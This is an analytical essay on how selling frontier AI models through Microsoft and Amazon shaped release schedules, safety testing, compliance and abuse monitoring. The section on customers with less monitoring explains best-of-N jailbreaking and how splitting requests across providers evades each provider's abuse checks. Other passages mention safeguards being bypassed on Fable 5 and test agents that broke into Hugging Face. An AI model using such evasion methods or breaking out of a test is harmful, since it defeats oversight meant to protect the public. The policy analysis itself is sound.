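The DSB was still of some use. If Toner was right about the GPT-4 enhancements, the board had refused or not yet given approval for two of the three, so it did not simply approve whatever the companies submitted. It also made the companies write down their evidence before a release, when no law required this and most labs had no comparable process. If a lab had released GPT-4 alone, no outside company would have had any claim to see that evidence, but no partner would have put an unreleased model into a search engine either.

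If Microsoft had built GPT-4 itself, the chain of command would have been clearer. Its own executives would have approved or refused the Indian test, with no second company to warn or second board to keep informed. They might still have made the same decision, since internal objections had not stopped the release of GitHub Copilot.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said publicly whether the DSB still operates under the agreements they renegotiated in October 2025 and April 2026. The board would fit awkwardly with the present arrangement because OpenAI can now sell its models through Microsoft's competitors, which might reasonably object to Microsoft helping to decide when they get new models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also gives distributors no vote on releases. Microsoft can still keep a model out of Bing or Copilot without a joint board.

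## How partners' money and deadlines affected release timing

Microsoft did not need to go through the DSB to influence when OpenAI released a model. An investor can make its next payment depend on a lab's revenue, which gives the lab a reason to sell sooner. A distributor can plan a product that needs a new model by a certain date. Labs also hurry to beat their rivals, and would probably do so even without a partner. Only the pressures from investors and distributors come directly from outsourcing, but a tester who has one week to examine a model may not know which pressure set the schedule.

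Most of the evidence about Microsoft's role comes from Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents for a January 2026 article and warned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Microsoft declined to comment. The selection may leave out messages in which Microsoft urged patience. But because Microsoft was also a defendant, Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to include any message in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to skip a safety test, and GeekWire describes no such message.

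### The $100 million revenue target

In 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, then vice president for applied AI and partnerships, recorded this in her notes at the time. Altman had told employees that Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott said OpenAI needed to reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business with large companies.

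A condition like this can make a small amount of revenue very valuable. If $100 million in revenue secured $10 billion in new investment, each dollar of revenue helped bring in as much as $100. In the formula for a commercial release decision, G would then include the next investment as well as the product's sales, so a lab could have good reason to release a model that would hardly pay for itself.

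Murati's account of what Microsoft wanted came second-hand from Altman. She also testified that Altman told different people opposite things, and a chief executive who wants more sales may find it useful to say that the investor insists on them. Still, the condition would have been ordinary for an investor to set. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that it could have lost its $10 billion, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return on its investments. That was about seven times what it had invested.

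Microsoft also earned money whenever OpenAI used its cloud. In 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the capped return on the investment. Azure revenue starts to grow as soon as people use a model, which gave Microsoft a reason to favor early release. But its stake in OpenAI gave it some reason to be patient, since a serious accident could have made the stake worthless.

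Altman seemed eager to satisfy Microsoft even before the target. While negotiating an earlier investment in February 2021, he told the company's executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Even so, the target does not seem to have shortened GPT-4's testing. OpenAI shared the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and selling it that autumn would have been an obvious way to raise revenue, but OpenAI waited until March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, puts the testing period at six months. OpenAI did release ChatGPT before the end of 2022, but did not charge for it until the following February, so subscriptions could not have helped the company meet the 2022 target.

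Amazon's 2026 promise of up to $20 billion more for Anthropic could create a similar incentive, because that money depends on commercial milestones.

### Nadella's texts about a paid ChatGPT

In mid-January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT came out, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said the date was flexible. He wrote that his only real reason for rushing was that OpenAI had run out of computing capacity and was giving users a bad experience. He asked whether Nadella had a preference.

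"Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella replied. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had. Altman answered that legal issues had delayed charging users. OpenAI was serving 6 million daily ChatGPT users, the most it could, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. It launched the $20-a-month subscription on February 1, about a week after Microsoft made its $10 billion investment.

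The texts are direct evidence that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to make money quickly, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the public already had ChatGPT and the two men were discussing when to charge for it. OpenAI also had a strong reason to hurry regardless of what Nadella preferred, because millions of people were waiting for access. Altman's question is perhaps more revealing than Nadella's answer, since the head of the lab was offering to fit a launch date around his largest investor's wishes. He might have made the same offer about a new model.

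Microsoft had no formal right to set release dates. Its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", which included mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. GeekWire's description of those rights does not include model releases.

Microsoft had more influence over the people who could delay a release. While Altman was negotiating his return in November 2023, he asked Nadella and Scott about candidates for OpenAI's new board. Nadella rejected one, and Scott answered another suggestion with a "strong no", then "Strong strong no." The public version of the messages hides the candidates' names, and nothing in it suggests that either man chose directors for their views on release dates. But the board was supposed to protect OpenAI from its investors. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors",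 according to Piedmont Exedra.

### Products that needed a model by a date

Bing is the clearest case of a partner's product determining when a model was released, since Microsoft twice gave the public access to GPT-4 before OpenAI did. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's vice president for consumer marketing, defended this approach in February 2023. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios, in an interview quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

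Microsoft was hurrying its own product, using a model it already had. As a result, some of the public used GPT-4 early, while OpenAI was still testing the version it would sell itself. GeekWire's account mentions no deadline from Microsoft for OpenAI to deliver a model, though there could be one in a contract or in a message that the court has not made public.

A distributor creates a deadline for a lab mainly when it wants a model that the lab has not finished. When Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would pass requests to ChatGPT, ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half, so Apple could have offered the feature without a new model from OpenAI. The same is true of Alexa+, Amazon's newer voice assistant, to the extent that it relies on versions of Claude that Anthropic already sells. Apple's 2026 agreement to build its next models on Gemini could create a deadline, but for Google,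 another large technology company.

### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Directors Helen Toner and McCauley got no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was less surprised but thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate processes for decisions that could affect its mission.

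Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but conceded that he probably had not sent an email about this particular release.

His defense is partly persuasive. Directors who know that a product is coming can ask about its safety before anyone sets a date, and a model that customers already use is less likely to prove dangerous in unexpected ways. But a free chatbot reaches many people who would never have used the model through a programming interface. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and the directors lost their chance to ask whether OpenAI was ready for an audience that large.

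Their complaint was about notice and does not establish that OpenAI skipped any tests. The documents GeekWire describes contain no request from Microsoft for the launch. But the two companies had been negotiating the $10 billion investment since the summer, so OpenAI had a financial reason to impress Microsoft.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Testers had to complete their work on catastrophic risks in one week, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before this testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person familiar with the matter told the Post. Fortune (2024), citing its own sources, reports that staff had nine days for the testing.

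A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had done practice runs in the weeks before and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She added that the company had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

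In April, the preparedness team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan would work only if the testers found any problem within the week and the Safety Advisory Group had time to understand the results. The team had warned the group that its time would be limited.

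Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass and were upset mainly that OpenAI treated the new process as an afterthought. The model was probably not dangerous enough for a rushed test to cause a catastrophe. But a lab that gets used to fitting its tests around a launch date may do the same with a more dangerous model. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI three months before the launch, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

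The people who spoke to the Post said OpenAI's own leaders set the date. Microsoft stood to gain from a new model it could sell on Azure, but that is true of almost every OpenAI release and is not evidence that Microsoft asked for a May release.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers now had only days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said, in a passage quoted by City AM. According to Storyboard18, the Financial Times's eight sources said that the tests had become less rigorous and that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into reducing risks. OpenAI was then about to release o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.

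When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which relies heavily on automated tests. Automation could explain part of the change, since a computer can finish in hours what used to take people weeks, but it doesn't adequately address testers' complaint that the work had become less thorough. Comparing the two periods is also a little unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step beyond its predecessor than most later models have been, and testers can reuse much of their work from one model to the next.

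City AM and Storyboard18 attribute the hurry to competition from Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, none of which sold OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also just raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, in a round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. By then, many investors besides Microsoft were hoping for rapid growth.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

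Labs have sometimes accepted delays or lost sales for safety, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on February 24 and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

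Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It offered the model, for cybersecurity work only, to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so managers made the decision outside the company's formal rules.

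Anthropic's cloud partners helped restrict access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Amazon Web Services' *Claude Mythos Preview* describes a "gated research preview" that gave priority to defensive work, and Google Cloud offered the model only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, which used the model to secure their own software. More than 40 other organizations received access. All three clouds sold the model to participants at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, though Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits.

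Anthropic attributes its decision to restrict Mythos to its own tests and does not mention any partner arguing for or against it. Partners may still have objected, since a system card would be unlikely to include a private complaint. But the cloud companies had good reasons to accept the restriction, because attackers could have used Mythos against their systems and early access gave them time to fix flaws first. They gave up some sales, but that loss was probably small compared with the damage from a serious break-in.

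The restriction on this class of models lasted about two months. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reports that on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked risky work in areas such as cybersecurity. It limited Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners.

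### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and stood to profit from Fable 5. But within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and believed it could help someone prepare a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

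The next day, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report, says Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week.

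Anthropic disputed that the flaw justified a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown prevented little harm.

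Jassy may not have wanted a shutdown. Nolan's sources, who were familiar with Amazon, said he had stressed that he was worried about every lab's most advanced models. The sources had an interest in making Amazon look less responsible for the order, but Amazon also had a financial reason to want its supplier's best models to stay on the market.

The episode is still strong evidence that a distributor can slow a lab down, even when doing so also does the distributor some harm. Amazon's researchers tested the safeguards after the launch, and their finding reached the government before Anthropic and Amazon had settled how serious it was. If Amazon had found the flaw before June 9, Anthropic might have repaired it, or argued about it, without cutting off its customers.

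The government then decided who could use the models. On June 26, it let some US companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). By the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector could use a later version, Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's cloud for government customers (Anthropic, 2026, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*).

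### How much of the hurry came from distributors

OpenAI tested longest when it depended most on its distributor, Microsoft. In 2022 it needed Microsoft's next investment and had a revenue target to meet, yet it spent about six months testing GPT-4. By 2025 it had other rich investors and several strong rivals, and its testers had only days. This pattern fits competition much better than pressure from Microsoft as the main reason for short tests, though three or four releases are too few to settle the matter and the models differed in many ways.

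The pressure that can be traced directly to distributors is therefore fairly limited. Microsoft openly wanted revenue, and it released GPT-4 to the public too early through its own products. There is no comparable evidence that it made OpenAI cut short a test of a model OpenAI was about to release. With Mythos and Fable 5, Anthropic's distributors cooperated with one restriction and helped, perhaps unintentionally, to bring about another.

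The partners' indirect influence was probably larger. Microsoft paid for much of the computing behind ChatGPT, which pushed Google into releasing Bard within months, and Amazon later helped Anthropic become a serious rival to OpenAI. Without that money, the labs might have had fewer strong competitors in 2024 and 2025 and less reason to hurry. But Microsoft would also have added a competitor if it had spent its billions on its own models.

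## Whether selling through enterprise clouds brought compliance culture into the labs

Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds brought the labs customers such as banks and government agencies, which rarely share their records with a supplier until it has answered a long security questionnaire and produced an auditor's report. If the labs became more disciplined to satisfy these customers, that would be a safety gain from outsourcing. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive in 2026 that large companies already favor AI suppliers that can demonstrate disciplined testing and red teaming. He thought even a voluntary federal review of new models could send more business to suppliers with "slower, more predictable release engineering."

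That was a prediction. The formal requirements that buyers already place on a cloud supplier are mostly about protecting their own data.

### What large buyers ask for

Buyers usually ask first for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a supplier's controls over customer data, such as limits on who can log in to its systems and methods for detecting intruders. The more demanding version, Type II, covers how the controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must convince an auditor that it has a working system for finding and dealing with security risks.

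The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 42001 in December 2023 as the first global management standard specifically for AI, according to Ontra, a software company that holds the certificate. To be certified, a company needs policies, risk assessments, monitoring and clearly assigned responsibilities. As with ISO 27001, the auditor checks how the company manages risk, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

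Federal agencies generally need a cloud service to have authorization from FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud suppliers. In August 2025 the program began prioritizing chatbots for federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) required features such as single sign-on and control over each user's access, and a guarantee that customers' data would stay separate. A chatbot also needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. None of the criteria concerned whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

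Buyers also negotiate over data and legal risk. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* says that the company does not train foundation models on customers' data without their permission, and that customers may not deliberately get around Copilot's safety filters. In September 2023 Microsoft added an indemnity, promising to defend and pay for customers sued for copyright infringement over what Copilot wrote, as long as they had left Microsoft's filters and other guardrails on. OpenAI announced similar protection that November, and Anthropic in December. Here the distributor did move first and the labs followed within months, though they may have been competing for the same customers.

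### Which came first

If cloud partnerships made the labs adopt these standards, the certificates should have followed the partnerships fairly closely. For OpenAI, they mostly did not.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI |
| August 2023 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise and advertises it as SOC 2 compliant |
| September 2023 | Amazon announces its investment in Anthropic |
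| September 2024 | Anthropic launches its own Claude plan for large companies |
| November 2024 | Amazon's cloud division announces ISO 42001 certification for Bedrock |
| January 2025 | Anthropic announces ISO 42001 certification |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | FedRAMP gives ChatGPT Enterprise priority |
| April 2026 | OpenAI receives its own FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level |
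| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |

OpenAI had been Microsoft's partner for four years when it started selling ChatGPT to large companies itself. OpenAI says it now has an ISO 27001 certificate that covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, with extensions for cloud security and personal data. StackPosture, which tracks suppliers' certificates, lists OpenAI as also holding an ISO 42001 certificate by June 2026.

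Government sales show most clearly why the delay could be so long. An agency that rented a GPT model on Azure could rely on Microsoft's authorization for the service, but OpenAI needed its own to sell ChatGPT to agencies directly. According to OpenAI (2026), its security and engineering staff gathered evidence for the new authorization and went through rounds of review. OpenAI received it in the same month that its new contract with Microsoft allowed it to sell all its products through any cloud.

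A distributor can therefore hold the certificates instead of the lab. A lab with no large partner would probably have needed a security audit as soon as it wanted to sell to a bank, so the partnership may have slowed the spread of compliance into OpenAI, and direct sales may then have sped it up.

Anthropic's record fits the idea of influence from its partner somewhat better. Amazon obtained ISO 42001 certification for Bedrock, through which it sells Claude, two months before Anthropic obtained its own. Anthropic also hoped its certificate would give "further assurance to our partners and the public" (Anthropic, 2025). But the standard was only about a year old, so both companies may have been responding to the same buyers. Amazon's certificate also covered services for reading documents and transcribing speech. AWS presents the certificate as evidence of its own responsible-AI practices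 and does not mention requiring one from its suppliers.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

New laws seem to have affected how OpenAI documents the dangers of its models more directly than selling through enterprise clouds has. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU code. The framework cites ISO 42001 as an influence on OpenAI's approach to risk, and ISO 27001 and SOC 2 as standards for its security program. It does not cite demands from customers or distributors as a reason for the document.

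The framework is broader than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older framework sets for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from the older framework in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined danger levels for it. OpenAI has defined three levels for loss of human control, though it says most of that scale may still change substantially.

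For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the top two levels of the legal framework closely match High and Critical in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches Critical would therefore usually reach the top legal level too, so the legal framework would add little to the voluntary one.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new framework and decides which are necessary. The chief compliance officer may propose changes, as may the general counsel and the heads of security and preparedness. OpenAI does not name its chief compliance officer or give that officer any part in approving a model. Important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days.

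The framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release, so the chief executive or a designee still decides. The lawyers control the document that explains the process to regulators, not the process itself.

Some of the paperwork could still affect a decision. OpenAI has to write down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. If it later has good reason to believe the reasoning has been seriously undermined, it must reassess models covered by EU law and update its report. A manager who has to sign a specific explanation may notice a weak argument that would have passed in a meeting, and regulators can compare the explanation with what happened later. But the new framework, like the older one, gives no number for acceptable risk.

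GPT-6 Astra became a test of the arrangement about ten weeks after the new framework came out. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework to explain the pause and later release, and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Lawyers may have influenced either decision privately, but there is no public evidence that the new framework changed the outcome.

### Certificates and release decisions

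OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers the first half of 2025, when its testers told the Financial Times that they had only days to examine new models. These facts are compatible because an auditor can find that OpenAI properly controls access to customer data without checking whether a biologist had enough time to test o3.

The scope of a certificate can also exclude the most dangerous work. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers services OpenAI sells to companies, schools and programmers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were running in an internal test of hacking ability rather than in one of those services. OpenAI says its wider security program also protects unreleased models, so the certificate's narrow scope does not mean the company neglected them. But a customer who saw the certificate would have learned nothing about that test.

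Anthropic had held its ISO 42001 certificate for a year when it dropped its promise to pause development. This did not require breaking the standard, because a company can meet a management standard while changing the risks it accepts, provided it manages the change properly. The certificate makes it more likely that someone at Anthropic is responsible for assessing a risk, but outsiders can learn much less from it about whether that person can stop a launch.

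Compliance has affected which features some customers get. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government version of ChatGPT on the web supports only ordinary chat, and programmers must send their requests through a separate government address. OpenAI adds features to this version through a formal process for notifying the government of significant changes. Some federal workers therefore use a more limited product, even though OpenAI has already released the same models to everyone else.

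Business customers can also push against safety. They generally want a supplier to keep as little of their data as possible, while a lab looking for misuse may want to keep records long enough to investigate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue still grew 45 percent in three months, so Anthropic could evidently bear the slowdown. But a lab that cared only about pleasing these customers would delete their data sooner.

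Anthropic's plan to go public has brought another kind of formality. Mowshowitz argues that its registration filing, the S-1, mentions existential risk only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. Some of this may be presentation, since investors may not want to hear that a company would give up large profits to avoid a disaster. Still, the filing shows that a lab doesn't necessarily talk more openly about catastrophe as it becomes more like an established company.

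OpenAI's new program of embedded assessments borrows more useful practices from auditing. The four outside research groups must disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, and OpenAI has set out procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. Unlike a SOC 2 auditor, these groups examine the safety of the models themselves. If enterprise buyers asked for this kind of report before signing, their demands would address catastrophic risk much more directly.

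### Microsoft as a gatekeeper

A distributor can also impose standards by refusing to sell a model until it passes a review. In 2025, Microsoft added models from two controversial developers, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, to its Azure catalog.

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on January 20. It published the weights, so Microsoft could offer the model without a partnership. Nine days later R1 was available on Azure, and Microsoft said it had put the model through red teaming, automated tests of its behavior and security reviews. Engineers can run many tests in nine days, but the review did not delay R1 for long. A longer delay would have protected the public very little, since anyone could already download the model.

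In April, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 with further training that answered political questions the original avoided and produced less harmful content. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, may have been referring to this version when he told a Senate hearing in May that the company had gone inside DeepSeek's model and removed harmful side effects. He also said that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's own app because it was concerned about Chinese propaganda and data going to China. Running the weights on Azure avoided the data problem but not the propaganda problem, which came from the model's training.

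The new version came about eleven weeks after Microsoft started offering the original, so Microsoft had not required the change before offering the model. Microsoft could make the change only because DeepSeek had published the weights. With a closed model, a distributor usually has to ask the developer for changes or rely on filters.

xAI's models needed an agreement between the companies. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would host Grok 3, five days after the Grok chatbot on X, Musk's social network, had begun raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Azure customers write their own instructions, so this was a weaker reason to refuse the model than it might seem, though it was a good reason to ask how carefully xAI controlled its products.

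Microsoft took more care with Grok 4, which xAI released in July, the day after Grok had praised Hitler on X. The Verge reported that Microsoft's red teaming that month produced ugly results and that the company planned to start with a private preview. Grok 4 became generally available on Azure in late September, about twelve weeks after its release. That gap and the reported test results together are fairly good evidence that the review delayed Grok 4. The gap alone would be weak evidence, because Grok 3 had also taken about three months to reach Azure, and in that case the companies first had to make a deal.

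Even then, the delay affected only Azure customers, and xAI continued to sell Grok 4 directly. There is little sign that DeepSeek or xAI changed its own testing to satisfy Microsoft. Either might have cared more if it had sold mainly through Azure, as OpenAI once did to businesses.

Microsoft also demands less of models it lists in the Azure catalog than of models it uses in Copilot. It takes responsibility for all the systems behind Copilot, including the model and its safeguards. A company that rents a model on Azure to build its own software is responsible for choosing the model, writing its instructions and managing the finished application's safety systems. Microsoft can reasonably sell a model that it would not put into Word, but a customer might mistake a catalog listing for a stronger endorsement than it is.

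### Are the labs still lean?

OpenAI had 375 employees when Microsoft presented the new Bing in February 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. That was only slightly more people than had worked on responsible AI at Microsoft the year before. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. Companies this small could not have copied Microsoft's review process without giving up most of their other work.

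Both grew quickly. By the end of the year OpenAI had about 770 employees and Anthropic about 300. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of that year. Most of the new staff were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, including specialists who help businesses use OpenAI's tools. Reuters could not immediately verify the plan. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing.

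Anthropic is still "lean" in the sense that it has few employees for the amount of business it does. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that it brought in $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, about twice the estimate for Meta, which has roughly 67,000 employees. Anthropic also has fewer than three employees for every hundred at Microsoft. But it is no longer so small that the people who trained a model can settle its release among themselves. With 5,300 employees, it has room for compliance staff and for the layers of management that Microsoft hoped to avoid when it turned to OpenAI.

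A lab can also pay people in ways that affect their judgment about a release. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026. Stock made up about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion total. Many of the employees who receive Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports presumably own shares that could lose value if the company delays a model or releases one that causes a disaster.

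## Who polices misuse when a lab's model is sold by another company

Once a model is on sale, someone has to watch for customers who use it to run scams, write malware or plan attacks. The company whose computers receive the prompts is usually in the best position to do this. When a large technology company rents out a lab's model on its own cloud, it is often better placed than the lab to catch misuse, even though the lab knows the model better.

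### One request, three routes

Suppose someone at an insurance company asks Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, for code to break into a web server. If the insurer buys directly from Anthropic, the request goes to a service Anthropic runs, where classifiers check it immediately. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place whenever a request looked dangerous.

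Anthropic then keeps the prompt and answer for 30 days while automated systems search them for misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that employees cannot normally read these records. A few approved reviewers can open a record in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag it, and each access is recorded in a tamper-proof log.

If the insurer rents the same model on Bedrock, Amazon runs it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply, but AWS stores the records for up to 30 days and scans them with its own systems, and its staff may read the flagged ones. AWS's *Data retention* says Anthropic receives none of this material.

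On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models separately from ChatGPT and OpenAI's own service for programmers. Filters check each prompt and answer, and other software looks for repeated behavior that suggests abuse. If that software finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts for review, usually by another AI model and, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Microsoft promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts.

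| | Claude Fable from Anthropic | Claude Fable on Bedrock | OpenAI models on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | Amazon | Microsoft |
| Who stores prompts for abuse checks | Anthropic | Amazon | Microsoft |
| Who may read flagged prompts | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Amazon staff | Microsoft staff |
| Who can suspend the customer | Anthropic | Amazon | Microsoft |
| What the lab can see | Stored prompts and answers, under strict controls | No prompts or answers | No prompts or answers |

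If AWS suspects abuse, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply. In their public documentation on monitoring, neither AWS nor Microsoft mentions telling the lab about a suspension. Their private contracts with the labs may require them to do so. If the contracts don't, a customer whom Microsoft suspends for abuse might be able to continue with an OpenAI account.

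Anthropic also needs Amazon's help to withdraw a model from Bedrock. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon had little reason to refuse, since Anthropic was following a government order. A request based only on Anthropic's own safety concerns would be a harder test of Amazon's willingness to cooperate.

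### Customers with less monitoring

On Azure, approved customers can opt out of having Microsoft store their prompts for human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft concedes that without human review, detection "may be less accurate".

AWS's rules for storing traffic on Bedrock depend on which lab made the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to store nothing, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable, it normally stores all traffic. If an attacker divides a job into requests that each look innocent and the classifier flags none of them, AWS would normally have a record to examine later for Claude Fable, but not for most OpenAI models.

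Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If an attacker sends 300 versions of nearly the same request, a system that checks each one separately and keeps no history will probably let at least one through. A stored history would reveal the repetition. But if the attacker splits the requests evenly between Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company sees only a third of them. The lab could combine the records if the cloud companies shared them, but those companies promise their business customers that they won't.

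There are good reasons for those promises. A hospital or law firm may have no right to show its records to another company, and a large store of private conversations is a target for thieves. Amazon may also be better than Anthropic at judging some suspicious accounts, because it can see what else they do on its cloud. Anthropic is more likely to recognize a new way of defeating Claude's safeguards, but it is hard to fix a weakness without seeing how people exploit it.

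Outsourcing is only partly to blame for this blind spot. Anthropic had also let some direct customers use its earlier models without any storage of their prompts. But when a distributor runs the model, the lab may see none of the prompts even if the distributor stores them.

### The argument over Fable 5's records

Anthropic tried to get around the problem when it launched Fable 5. Bedrock customers who wanted the model had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review. AWS warned customers that their data would leave its "data and security boundary".

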